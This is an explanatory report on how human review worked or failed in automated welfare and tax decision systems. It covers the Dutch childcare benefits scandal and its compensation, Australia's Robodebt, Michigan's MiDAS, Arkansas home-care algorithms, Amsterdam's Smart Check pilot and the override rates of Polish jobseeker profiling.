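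A list like this can undermine a good review. Suppose an official checks the couple's file and decides they made an honest mistake. If the suspicion stays on the list, a colleague who handles their income tax two years later may still treat them as fraudsters. Besides the power to restore the benefit, the official would need the power to remove the entry or to refer it to someone who must remove it.

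The data protection regulator fined the authority €2.75 million in December 2021 for its use of nationality data and €3.7 million in April 2022 for the blacklist. The fines went from one part of the state to another and compensated no parents. Some people are still trying to find out whether they were listed. Raad van State's *Minister van Financiën moet nieuw besluit nemen op AVG-verzoek* (2026), a summary of a Council of State ruling of 30 September, concerns two citizens who had asked whether they were. The court ordered the finance minister to decide again, partly because nobody had searched the authority's "data vault" and other restricted digital storage.

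### How much of the harm came from the model

The authority selected families to investigate both with the model and by hand. Amnesty International reports that after a fraud alert involving 120 to 150 people of Ghanaian nationality, officials investigated all 6,047 applicants of that nationality. At least 97 per cent had nothing to do with the alert. The 232 families in the Ombudsman's report came under suspicion because of the childminding agency they used, not their individual risk scores.

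If the authority had kept the model but recovered only what it had overpaid, the model would still have flagged the invented couple and the stopped payments would still have hurt them, but they would have owed €192. The debts were so large because of how the authority and the courts interpreted the law. Under its fraud policy, the authority then treated debtors as fraudsters and refused them time to pay.

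The model did help determine who faced those rules. If two families each underpaid by €200 and only the one without Dutch citizenship scored high enough to be checked, only that family lost €19,200. A proportionate recovery rule would have reduced the loss without ending the discrimination. But nationality was one of dozens of factors, so its use alone doesn't show how many families would have escaped selection without it.

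The law, the fraud policy and the courts therefore seem to explain most of how severe the harm was, while the model and the manual searches explain more of who was harmed. Better reviewers of individual scores would have helped some families, mainly by preventing the early stop in payments, but they could have done little about demands for full repayment while the highest court required them.

The main investigations differ in emphasis because they addressed different questions. The first parliamentary committee, which published *Unprecedented Injustice* in December 2020, established what had happened to the parents. The data protection regulator examined whether the authority had handled personal data lawfully. Amnesty International focused on racial profiling by the model, which it called "a small but important and underreported aspect" of the scandal, and did not attribute all the harm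 to discrimination.

The committee of inquiry held 40 public hearings in 2023 to find out how the injustice had been possible, and looked at fraud policy well beyond childcare. It blamed all three branches of government. In its summary, the committee listed unsubstantiated risk scores among the factors that made the harm worse, along with poor legislation, budget cuts and the failure to distinguish mistakes from fraud. It also warned that the same patterns persist.

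Their remedies therefore mostly address different failures. Amnesty International wants a ban on self-learning algorithms in public decisions that significantly affect people and, in areas such as benefit fraud, on systems whose workings are hidden from users. The committee wants a right to personal contact with the government, better legal aid and, eventually, the abolition of the benefits system. A ban on self-learning algorithms would not have reduced the couple's debt, and citizenship would have stayed in the risk score even with a right to personal contact.

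The committee's findings also complicate Green's proposal that elected bodies approve an algorithm before an agency uses it. Dutch MPs passed the laws behind the scandal, and the committee found that they and journalists had pushed for a tougher fraud policy. A parliament that wanted such a policy might well have approved the model. Public justification could still have helped by forcing the authority to explain why it gave people points for not being Dutch.

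### Paying tens of thousands of families

In December 2020 the government promised at least €30,000 to every parent it had wrongly accused. Amnesty International reported that by June 2021 about 42,000 parents had come forward and 19,000 had received €30,000 or more. It objected that a fixed sum ignored individual circumstances and included no specific compensation for discrimination. It also reported that poor cooperation between authorities, changing political demands and a complicated procedure were already causing delays.

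The state can make a flat payment without valuing each family's losses, so people in urgent need get money sooner. But €30,000 is far too much for someone who repaid €500 and had no other loss, and far too little for someone who lost a house. The state therefore needed a second process to assess the larger losses, and that process has become the bottleneck.

Parents can now claim further damages either by listing their losses on a government website, MijnHerstel, or by telling their story to SGH, a foundation set up by Princess Laurentien, which then works out an amount. 1848.nl's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)* (2026), a government progress report, says that the website opened last winter, after officials had completed nearly all the full assessments of parents' cases. The website can produce an offer within a month. SGH takes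 about three times as long, and in some regions parents first have to join a waiting list.

Even so, four in five choose SGH, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). The finance ministry had hoped more would use the faster route. The parents' choice is understandable, because the ministry is responsible for the tax authority that accused them, and on its website they must once again fill in a form and state what they are entitled to. Talking to a foundation is slower but gives them the personal contact they were denied the first time.

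SGH settles about 300 claims a month and would need to settle at least 675 for the government to make every entitled parent an offer by the end of 2027. Palmen, now the state secretary responsible for the compensation, has appointed a task force to speed up the process. Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026) reports that the government still expects to miss the target, and that each extra year would cost about €200 million. Some parents are already claiming penalty payments because the state has missed its deadlines.

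The total budget is heading towards €12 billion, and thousands of objections are waiting for a decision, according to NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*. Parents who once waited for the authority to answer an objection about their benefit may now be waiting again, this time over their compensation. Enneking (2026), in *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken*, describes an October bill that would clarify which steps parents and municipalities must take, and by when.

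A flat payment can also go to people who were never victims. If 20,000 parents received the €30,000 minimum by mistake, it would cost €600 million, about 5 per cent of the expected budget. The state could avoid most of these errors by examining every file before paying anyone, but real victims would then wait even longer. After years of demanding proof from parents who couldn't supply it, the government had good reason to err in their favour. A smaller emergency payment, followed by the rest after a full assessment, might still have helped families quickly with less money at risk.

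The number of people with a claim may grow. In *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, the MPs Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) asked the government about a judgment published on 25 November. A court in The Hague had held the state liable for harm to the children of an affected parent. Children don't apply for childcare benefit, so a review limited to the original decision would not have considered their losses.

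Compensation on this scale needs its own assessors, deadlines and appeals, and each can fail in the same way as the original review. Even a generous sum can't give a family back a lost home or the years it spent in debt. Compensation is also much more expensive than checking a claim in time. The minimum payment is more than 150 times the €192 that the authority would have overpaid the invented couple.

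### Review before the consequences

In April 2024 the government asked the data protection regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, whether it needed new legislation for automated selection in taxes and benefits. *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024), the regulator's reply of 10 October, allows public bodies to select people by risk without a specific law only if they meet five conditions. They must investigate and deal with the risk of discrimination beforehand, and keep checking for it periodically. The consequences of being selected may begin only after meaningful human intervention, which the regulator repeated in its 2025 letter. Selection must not automatically have other significant effects, and the person must be able to find out about the selection.

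The regulator accepts that a request for more information, or an ordinary check that takes some time, normally isn't a significant consequence. Storing a risk score or sharing it for other purposes would readily count as one, which is the problem the blacklist created. Stopping a family's childcare benefit is clearly more serious than asking for an invoice, so under this advice a person would have had to examine the couple's file before stopping their benefit.

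Dutch law lets public bodies make many financial decisions without first hearing the person concerned, provided that an objection can fully undo the harm. In its advice, the regulator also infers that an automated system must detect when an objection may not be able to do so. If a demand for payment is surprising or large for someone's income, and having to pay it soon could force them into irreversible steps, the system should set the case aside so that they can respond. A demand for €19,200 from a couple who had just lost €1,600 a month would be a strong candidate for this. The safeguard would protect them even if they didn't know how to object.

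The reviewer must know how the selection process works and how it influences the final decision. This requirement alone would have ruled out the old childcare procedure, in which the official saw a high score without any reasons. The regulator later made a more modest demand, that the official understand at least in outline how a tool selects someone. That seems sufficient, because an official who knows that the model reacted to a gap between invoices and payments can look for the missing €200 without understanding how the model calculates its weights.

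In that letter, dated 8 August, the regulator moved from advice to what it called an urgent request. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan* (2025) gave the tax authority until 1 December to produce a plan for testing its selection tools. These tools belong to the departments that deal with taxpayers, businesses and tax crime, not to the benefits department, so the request is a test of whether the wider organisation has learned from the scandal.

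In the annexes to its letter, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens reports that 40 per cent of the tools used selection criteria based on general experience, and fewer than 10 per cent used statistical analysis. For almost 15 per cent, nobody had recorded where the criteria came from. The oldest tool dated from the mid-1990s. Very few had been tested for bias, and none had undergone a human rights assessment. The regulator recommended comparing the people a tool selects with a random sample, which would show whether the tool picks out some groups unusually often. The childcare authority could have run the same comparison on applicants without Dutch citizenship.

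The tax authority, the Belastingdienst, delivered its plan on time. In February 2026 the regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, called the plan a solid basis for improvement but warned that delays could lead to tougher enforcement (*Beoordeling Plan van Aanpak*, 2026). The Belastingdienst aims to finish testing the tools with the greatest potential risks by 31 December 2026 and to correct any faults afterwards. A faulty tool could therefore stay in use for some time after testing reveals the fault.

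The authority's definition of meaningful intervention relied heavily on whether an official could judge if a selection was justified. In the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Bijlage 1 bij Brief Beoordeling Plan van Aanpak selectie-instrumenten*, the regulator replied that the official must also be able to consider individual circumstances and change the automated decision. The childcare scandal supports the regulator, because an official who recognised that the couple had made an honest mistake could not have prevented the injustice without the power to depart from full recovery.

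In November 2026 the regulator published its findings on the authority's data protection from 2024 to mid-2026. Dagblad010's *Belastingdienst voldoet niet aan privacyregels, oordeelt waakhond* (2026) reports that the authority fell short on ten of the twelve subjects examined. More than two years after the regulator was asked for advice, the authority still couldn't show that meaningful human intervention was taking place, though this doesn't prove that its officials approve every selection without thinking. It was also doing too little to prevent discrimination in its selection criteria. The junior finance minister called the report sharp in a letter to parliament, published in 1848.nl's *Staat van de gegevensbescherming bij de Belastingdienst* (2026). A spokesperson for the authority said it would take several more years to get data protection in order everywhere.

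## Other welfare systems where review failed or worked

Australians whom the government wrongly accused of owing welfare money could appeal to a tribunal, and most of those who challenged the method used to calculate their debts won. The government kept calculating debts the same way. An organisation can correct hundreds of individual cases without correcting the system, which requires changing the rule, software or practice that caused the mistake and finding the other people it affected.

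### Robodebt's arithmetic

From July 2015 to November 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services (DHS) used an automated process, which became known as Robodebt, to look for people who had been overpaid benefits while earning wages. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), it took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over a period and compared the result with what the person had declared each fortnight, a method called *income averaging*.

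Suppose Ben earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses his job and claims benefits for the other thirteen fortnights, correctly declaring that he has no wages. His employer tells the tax office that he earned A$13,000 that year. The system averages this to A$500 for each of the year's 26 fortnights. To simplify the real rules, say that benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100 a fortnight. The system therefore calculates that Ben was overpaid A$200 in each of the thirteen fortnights he claimed, a debt of A$2,600. A 10 per cent penalty brings the demand to A$2,860, although Ben owes nothing.

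Like Ana's payroll total, the tax figure in this example is accurate, but the agency draws the wrong conclusion from it. Australian law based entitlement on a person's actual income in each fortnight, so that people got help when they needed it. Averaging matches that income only if the person earned the same amount throughout the period.

### What staff stopped checking

DHS had compared tax and benefit records for years before Robodebt. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), which reproduces the overview from the official inquiry's report, describes how staff handled mismatches then. Each year they selected about 20,000 of the files most likely to involve an overpayment. A compliance officer read the file, contacted the person and, if that didn't settle the matter, required the employer to supply detailed pay information.

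Under Robodebt, DHS could raise a debt from tax data that neither the employer nor the recipient had confirmed. The recipient had to disprove it online, sometimes with five-year-old payslips, although the department's website had advised people to keep them for six months. Staff designing the letters deliberately left out the compliance division's telephone number, and managers told officers to direct people back to the website. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's 2017 report on the scheme, *Centrelink’s automated debt raising and recovery system*, describes automation replacing parts of the work that compliance officers had done by hand.

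In September 2016 DHS began sending 20,000 letters a week, as many as the files its officers had previously reviewed in a year. Its pilots had shown that only about 40 per cent of people made contact. Some of the rest had moved house, and others no longer looked at their government inbox. If someone didn't reply, the system averaged their income. By 27 January 2017, DHS had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online process.

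An officer who telephoned Ben's employer could have cleared up his case in minutes. But the expected savings depended on removing officers from these checks. If each check had taken an hour, DHS would have needed about 570 people working 35 hours a week just to keep up with the letters.

### Winning one debt at a time

The Administrative Appeals Tribunal (AAT) could set a debt aside, and repeatedly did. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports that the inquiry counted 431 cases in which the tribunal wasn't satisfied that a debt based on averaging was accurate, and 114 in which it accepted averaging. On those figures, the department's method failed in 79 per cent of the decisions that addressed it.

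Terry Carney, a law professor and tribunal member, ruled in March 2017 that the Robodebt method was unlawful, and did so four more times that year. Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, calculates that only about one Robodebt decision in 2,000 reached external review, so almost all the debts would have stood even if the tribunal had reversed every decision it reviewed. Most people first had to complete an internal review, and DHS sometimes declined to make the formal decision they needed to appeal.

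The tribunal held its first-tier hearings in private and didn't publish these rulings. An appeal by DHS would have moved the case to a public tier, where a loss would have been much harder to confine to one person. Carney estimates that around 210 rulings found the scheme unlawful, and the department appealed none of them. It followed the tribunal's orders for each claimant but otherwise continued the scheme. The DHS official who ran internal reviews later admitted never having read a key 2017 ruling, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023).

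The department could cite 114 decisions in its favour, although the inquiry found that they were made without considering the relevant law. A department is entitled to disagree with a tribunal, but it can ask a higher body to settle the question. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* quotes a 2021 judgment that the government could have spared people hardship by following the tribunal's decisions or appealing them.

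In one case DHS reversed a debt in a way that helped protect the scheme. A woman named Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, and government lawyers advised that income averaging couldn't prove she owed it. DHS could defend the method and get a ruling, or recalculate her debt from other evidence and hope the case would end. It recalculated the debt as zero, which was the right result for Masterton but did nothing for anyone else whose income DHS had averaged.

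### Who heard the legal warnings

The first warning came in late 2014, before the scheme existed, when lawyers at the Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. A briefing in February 2015 told ministers that DSS thought the plan needed new legislation. The proposal that went to cabinet the following month said it needed none and didn't mention averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at DHS, had intentionally misled DSS officers while the departments prepared that proposal.

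In January 2017, after weeks of news reports about false debts, DHS did use its power to pause the online process, and it worked on the problems people had experienced. The Ombudsman, who was investigating at the same time, asked about the legal position, and DSS supplied new internal advice that supported averaging as a last resort. When the Ombudsman pressed for earlier advice, DSS handed over the 2014 advice but falsely said that DHS had since changed the process. In April the Ombudsman reported that the scheme complied with the law, and DHS restarted it.

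The pause didn't help because DHS spent it fixing the service, and the Ombudsman, the only outside body examining the law, had false information. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at DSS, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It cleared four other people of corrupt conduct. It referred neither Withnell nor Wilson to prosecutors because key admissions could not be used as evidence in a criminal trial.

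Another chance came in August 2018, when an outside law firm told DSS in draft advice that averaging was not permissible. DSS never had the draft finalised and didn't act on it. The scheme ended only after the Solicitor-General, a senior legal adviser to the government, reached much the same conclusion in September 2019. In November the government settled a second Federal Court case, brought by a woman named Amato, and the court declared that averaged tax data alone couldn't establish a debt.

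Front-line staff had raised concerns too. The Canberra Times reports that several public servants told the inquiry that nobody had taken their concerns seriously. Riotact (2023) quotes a former employee who said colleagues had recognised from the first day that averaging was unfair and illegal. Many staff who sent in such accounts wanted to remain anonymous because they feared repercussions. The accounts show that some people close to the cases understood the fault, but we can't tell from them how many did.

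The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that managers review staff feedback and respond to it. It also recommended that, within three months of receiving draft legal advice, a department either have it finalised or record why not. Under that rule, DSS would have had to record in writing by November 2018 why it had left that year's draft unfinished. This would have made it harder to let the advice lapse unnoticed, though it wouldn't have forced DSS to stop the scheme.

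### What the Australian government paid

The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, according to the Federal Court of Australia. In 2020 the government agreed to refund about 381,000 people who had paid and to cancel what others still owed. A refund would return A$2,860 to someone in Ben's position, but not the interest on a loan taken out to pay that sum. A class action was settled for A$112 million in 2021, which left many claimants dissatisfied. The inquiry then published thousands of documents that their lawyers had never seen. The documents supported a new claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was.

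On 23 June 2026 the court approved a further settlement of up to A$548.5 million, of which A$475 million is for compensation. People who had repaid money they didn't owe can take a fixed A$1,750 without proving loss. Those who paid nothing, or whose recalculated debt was at least as large as what they had paid, can take A$1,000 if they show the demand harmed them. Either group can instead ask for an individual assessment, which allows up to A$50,000 for psychiatric illness and also covers further financial losses.

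The settlement includes people who became mentally ill after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt materially contributed to that death. It pays nothing to people who answered a Robodebt letter with income details that DHS then used to calculate a debt. The judge considered that exclusion fair because DHS had not based those debts on averaging, though these people may still have spent weeks searching for old payslips.

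The robodebt settlement in Australia lets people choose between a quick fixed sum and a slower individual assessment, which avoids some of the trouble the Dutch government had after the childcare benefits scandal. But claimants had to register, and about 125,000 did, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). That is less than a third of the 433,000 people who had received unlawful demands. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the agency sent its notices by post, email, text message or government inbox, so people who had missed the original debt letter could miss the notice as well. The administrator expects to finish the fixed payments in February 2027 and the individual ones in July 2028, nearly nine years after the scheme ended.

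### MiDAS: fraud findings without an investigator

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which compared claimants' records with those of employers. When the two conflicted, the system sent the claimant a questionnaire and could then issue a finding of fraud without staff examining the case. A finding could bring a penalty of four times the disputed benefit, plus interest. Claimants in a federal lawsuit alleged that MiDAS also spread quarterly earnings evenly across the weeks of the quarter, much as Robodebt did with annual earnings.

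The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) sets out what happened to two claimants. The judges were deciding whether people could sue for damages, so they assumed the allegations were true. The questionnaires allegedly didn't give the reason for the agency's suspicion, and many went only to an online account, with no letter or email telling the person to look there.

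Grant Bauserman had stopped claiming benefits in March 2014. That December the agency accused him of fraud and demanded $19,910. He objected in time, but the hearings office sent the case back to the agency, which took his tax refund in June 2015. It reviewed his evidence only later, and in September declared its findings "null and void". Teddy Broe didn't see the agency's accusation because he no longer used his online account. The agency took his tax refunds as well, rejected his appeal as late, then reconsidered and cleared him in November 2015.

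Both men eventually found someone who could reverse the decision and got their money back, but collection continued while they disputed it. Bauserman's objection had been open for about six months when the agency took his refund. If an objection had automatically stopped collection, he would have kept the money throughout, however slow the reviewer was.

When the state re-examined its MiDAS fraud findings, the agency withdrew 93 per cent of a first batch of 22,427 automated ones. A wider review covered 40,195 findings that the system had made alone, of which 85 per cent were wrong. It also covered 22,589 in which staff had played some part, and 44 per cent of those, nearly 10,000, were still wrong. The error rate was therefore about half as high when staff were involved, though they may have handled different kinds of case.

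The agency stopped issuing fully automated fraud findings in 2015, when claimants were already suing. Bauserman's lawsuit began that September but could proceed only after a dispute about deadlines was resolved. A third claimant, Karl Williams, dropped out because he had missed a six-month limit. The agency also argued that claimants already had remedies under unemployment law. The Michigan Supreme Court disagreed, because an appeal about benefits couldn't compensate someone for the unfair way the state had taken their property.

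The Michigan Supreme Court held in July 2022 that people can claim damages for violations of the state constitution unless the constitution assigns enforcement of the right to another branch of government or an adequate remedy already exists. Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022) reports a 4–3 vote. One dissenting judge argued that only the legislature may create a right to damages, a serious objection in a system that separates lawmaking from judging. But the legislature hadn't created one for these claimants. Michigan Public's *State Supreme Court says victims of jobless benefits system failure can seek* (2022) estimated that the case could cover as many as 40,000 people. Three months later the state agreed to a $20 million settlement, after seven years spent mostly on whether the claimants could sue.

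### Arkansas: nurses who could not change the hours

Until 2016, nurses in Arkansas visited older and disabled people on a public home care programme and used their own judgement to set each person's hours of help. The state then switched to an algorithm. Nurses still visited and filled in a long questionnaire, but software used the answers to place each person in one of a fixed set of groups, each with its own number of hours. The new system cut the care of Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and needs help to get out of bed, from 56 hours a week to 32.

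Arkansas reasonably wanted consistency, because two nurses might give different hours to people with the same needs. The algorithm did treat identical answers identically, but lawsuits revealed that it handled cerebral palsy incorrectly and left out some problems related to diabetes, and it made the same mistakes each time. A nurse who could see that someone needed more help could not change the hours. Polish advisers could override their country's jobseeker profiling system, at least on paper, but the Arkansas nurses had lost even that formal authority.

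A federal judge ruled in 2016 that the state's notices didn't explain the cuts well enough. In a separate case, a state judge temporarily stopped the department from using the algorithm to cut the claimants' hours, and the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld that order in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v Ledgerwood* in November 2017. The claimants had described going without food and sitting in soiled clothes, harm that back payments couldn't undo. A nurse with the power to pause the cuts might have done so at the first visit.

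In May 2018 the state judge struck down the rule behind the algorithm because the department hadn't properly told the public about the change before making it. The department tried to bring the method back through an emergency rule, and the judge blocked that too. A different assessment system followed in 2019. The ruling applied to people who had never sued, which no nurse's decision could have done. But it didn't settle how many hours Dobbs needed, and the state could in principle have adopted the same algorithm again after consulting the public properly.

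### Smart Check: a pilot the city ended

Amsterdam built Smart Check to flag welfare applications for closer review. The city let journalists from MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw examine the project, and they published their account in 2025. The model used fifteen characteristics, such as a person's assets and whether they had claimed before, and excluded nationality and gender. An investigator would still have examined each flagged application and decided what to do.

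The model didn't use nationality, but in early tests it still wrongly flagged people with a migration background more often than others. The team narrowed the gap by giving different weights to the past cases the model learned from. When the city tried the model on real applications for three months in 2023, the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It also flagged more applications than caseworkers did, but was no better at finding those with something wrong.

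Rutger Groot Wassink, the member of the city executive responsible for welfare, ended the project that November. A council of benefit recipients and their advocates had opposed it from early on but could only advise. Groot Wassink had the authority to stop it, and he had grounds that even a supporter of the model could accept, because in the pilot the model was neither fairer nor more accurate than the existing process.

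The decision was also cheap for Amsterdam, which had spent about €500,000 and had no debts to refund. In Australia, before the full Robodebt scheme began, the government expected its welfare integrity package to save A$1.7 billion, mostly through Robodebt. A pilot protects people only if someone is prepared to cancel the project when the results are bad. DHS had also run pilots, which revealed how few people responded, but it launched the online system without properly evaluating them.

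Amsterdam went back to selecting applications by hand. The pilot gave a reason to prefer manual selection to Smart Check, but testing the caseworkers fairly would require checking their decisions for the same differences between groups.

### Who could stop each system

| System | Pause | Reverse | Compensate | Escalate | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | DHS stopped the online process in January 2017, then restarted it | Tribunal, one debt at a time | Government, through refunds and two settlements | Staff, lawyers and tribunal members gave warnings that departments ignored or hid | Solicitor-General's advice and a Federal Court case, 2019 |
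| MiDAS | Bauserman's objection did not stop collection | Agency, months after taking the money | State, after a seven-year lawsuit | Claimants' lawyers took the fault to court | Agency stopped fully automated findings in 2015, as claimants sued |
| Arkansas home care | Courts, by temporary order | Nurses lost this power in 2016 | The 2017 and 2018 orders protected care but awarded no damages | Claimants' lawyers took the fault to court | State judge, because of inadequate public notice, 2018 |
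| Smart Check | City could end the pilot at any time | Investigator decided each flagged case | Not tested | Pilot results went to a politician who could act on them | City executive member, on the pilot results, 2023 |

In every case except Arkansas, someone could reverse individual outcomes, at least eventually. Amsterdam was the only case where evidence about the whole system promptly reached a person who was able and willing to stop it.

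### What a better reviewer could have fixed

A reviewer with enough time and the right documents could have prevented many of the Robodebts. The tax data were a reasonable starting point for an inquiry, but DHS broke the law when it treated the average as proof. An officer who obtained Ben's payslips would have been applying the law correctly. An officer told to check the averaging would have confirmed that A$13,000 divided by 26 is A$500 and approved the debt. Even done carefully, that check would have addressed the wrong question and made the scheme look better without making it lawful.

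In Michigan, the reviewers' main problem may have been a lack of information. If a claimant never sees the questionnaire, the file contains only the employer's version, and a conscientious official could easily read the claimant's silence as guilt. Sending a letter and waiting for an answer would have helped the official as much as the claimant. The error rate was still 44 per cent after a person was added, which is a reason to doubt that this was enough.

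Giving the Arkansas nurses their authority back would have let them restore hours for people like Dobbs, but it would not have fixed how the software treated diabetes. Somebody had to report that error to the software's maintainers. In Amsterdam an investigator could clear an innocent woman within a day, but couldn't prevent the model from sending more innocent women to be investigated, because it selected them before the investigator saw their files.

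A reviewer of individual cases could not have fixed the Australian cabinet proposal or the missing public notice in Arkansas. Someone above the reviewer needs the authority to change a rule, and someone has to collect the individual cases that show the rule is wrong. Carney examines how Australia has tried to arrange this. The tribunal that replaced the AAT in 2024 can refer a recurring problem to ministers, department heads or an advisory council. A department then has three months to report what it has done, but it is not obliged to fix the problem.

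The early results are mixed. After the old tribunal found in 2024 that officials had apparently assigned income to the wrong fortnights, the department suspended recovery of the affected debts fairly promptly. The new tribunal referred the issue to the council, its first such referral, but the council declined to hold an inquiry. The tribunal didn't detect a separate fault in the automatic cancellation of jobseekers' payments. The responsible department found that fault itself, but very late. A tribunal can only notice a pattern among the cases it receives, which in Robodebt meant about one in 2,000.

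Carney also asks what would happen to a scheme as inaccurate as Robodebt but lawful. The courts ended Robodebt on a point of law, so they could not end such a scheme the same way. In Britain, there were similar adverse findings about how Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, treated irregular earnings. They led to no change because the government successfully argued that rebuilding the system would cost too much. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that the Australian government consider creating a body to audit automated decisions for fairness and technical quality. Such a body could also examine lawful systems. The commission also recommended that the benefits agency stop collecting a debt while someone disputes it, unless a law expressly allows collection. That would protect people during the months or years before anyone corrects the system.

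### The systems nobody investigates

Inquiries follow disasters, so their reports are a poor guide to how often human review works. Before Robodebt, Australian compliance officers checked about 20,000 files a year. They may have caught nearly every false mismatch or missed a third of them, but no royal commission examined that work. When an agency's reviewers quietly correct a faulty rule in its first week, nobody has a reason to hold hearings. Even Smart Check might have gone largely unnoticed if the city had not opened its files to journalists.

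Politics also affects which failures come to light. Australia set up its royal commission only after a change of government in 2022, nearly three years after the scheme ended. Michigan's case became public largely through lawsuits, which document what claimants can allege and prove but seldom how staff worked day to day.

The warnings in these reports may have seemed less clear at the time than they do in hindsight. The 2014 advice on averaging was right, and managers had strong reasons to take it seriously. But large departments receive many objections to new schemes, and an inquiry into a scandal has little reason to collect the mistaken ones. Without a record of those, it is hard to say how many warnings a manager would have to act on to prevent another Robodebt, or how many sound schemes that would delay.

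## How often reviewers reverse automated outputs

The *reversal rate*, the share of reviewed automated outputs that reviewers change, is a better guide to ordinary review. Some organisations record it. Any rate above zero shows that somebody had the power to change an output and used it. But the record usually holds only the computer's answer and the reviewer's, so nobody can tell from it whether the unchanged outputs were right.

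### Poland's three profiles

The best-documented case is the Polish jobseeker system, which local employment offices used from 2014 to 2019. An adviser interviewed each unemployed person, and the software added up the scores for 24 answers, eight of which were already on file. Each answer scored between 0 and 8 points. According to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, a total above 22 put someone in the second of three profiles, and a total above 59 put them in the third. Women automatically received one extra point, so a woman who gave the same answers as a man with 59 points scored 60 and was placed in the third profile instead of the second.

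That one point could determine whether a person was eligible for training, apprenticeships and subsidised jobs, which were open to the second profile but not the third. About a third of all jobseekers were in the third profile, and the special programmes meant for them rarely existed. The two sociologists estimate that this affected 300,000 to 400,000 people a year. The third profile's one advantage was free health insurance without any duty to look for work.

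Advisers could override a jobseeker's profile, but the jobseeker could not appeal it. Poland's constitutional court criticised the lack of a legal framework for asking an office to change a profile.

Advisers could change the computer's profiles, but they accepted 99.4 per cent of them in the first half-year, according to labour ministry data reported in *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska, 2021). Just over half the advisers changed no profiles, and in almost a third of the offices nobody did. *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, gives the share of changed profiles as 0.58 per cent but doesn't give the total number of profiles. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people for each adviser, so that rate amounts to one or two changes per caseload. Changes probably became more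 common later, but they stayed below 4 per cent.

### What it cost to disagree

Advisers had to type a justification if they changed the computer's profile, but not if they accepted it. The software also displayed a warning that it recorded every change, and the ministry could inspect those changes.

Advisers also had little time. In December 2014 the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, which left about 20 seconds for each question the adviser had to ask. In 2015, 69 per cent of interviews took four minutes or less. If a justification took three minutes to write, changing a profile would have lengthened the average interview by more than half.

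Advisers also faced subtler pressures. Offices that got more people into work received extra money, which they could pay to staff as bonuses. One senior manager told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska about "picking raisins", meaning that the office invested in the people most likely to succeed. Advisers might see someone in the third profile only twice a year, but someone in the second as often as once a week, so moving a person up from the third profile could mean more meetings with someone who was harder to place. One adviser called it a "big plus" that people in the third profile took so little time.

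In its handbook, the ministry told staff that they could change a profile if they sensed a discrepancy between a jobseeker's attitude and answers, and presented this override partly as a defence against cheating. The 0.58 per cent figure combines changes in both directions, so some of those changes may have left the jobseeker worse off.

*When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) drew on interviews, documents and statistics and found that advisers were reluctant to overrule the algorithm even though they were critical of it, so automation bias does not readily explain the low rate. The paper attributes their reluctance partly to policy and to how the offices worked. *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) adds professional and technological factors. Training against over-reliance on computers would do little for advisers who already distrusted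 the algorithm. They needed more time and the ability to override it without coming under scrutiny.

### Changing the answers instead of the profile

The reversal rate also does not capture some of what Polish advisers did. One question asked what made it hard for the person to find work and offered 22 possible answers, none of which was homelessness or a criminal record. One adviser would tick "too much competition" for a homeless client if the problem seemed to be the lack of an address. Advisers also described making sure that such a person ended up in the third profile, whatever the score.

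An adviser can get a particular profile by choosing the answers that lead to it, without overriding the software. The software then records that the adviser accepted its output, although the adviser in effect chose the result. HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018) reports that many clerks treated the computer as the decision-maker, others used the profile as one part of a broader assessment, and some adjusted it to what the jobseeker wanted.

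These workarounds gave advisers more influence than the official figures suggest, but they were a poor safeguard. Jobseekers couldn't see which answers the adviser had ticked, so they couldn't correct them. Nobody could tell from the record whether an adviser had ticked the wrong box out of kindness or prejudice.

In a 2019 survey that helps to interpret the low rate, Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues asked one randomly chosen staff member in each of 190 offices what they did when a profile seemed wrong. Nine per cent never corrected it, 24 per cent usually didn't, 9 per cent did about half the time, 40 per cent usually did, and 18 per cent always did.

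If those answers mean that advisers corrected about 60 per cent of the profiles they thought wrong, and they changed fewer than 4 per cent of all profiles, then they thought fewer than 7 per cent were wrong. The software may usually have been right. But advisers may also have had too little time to form an opinion, changed the answers before the software used them, or overstated in the survey how often they overrode it.

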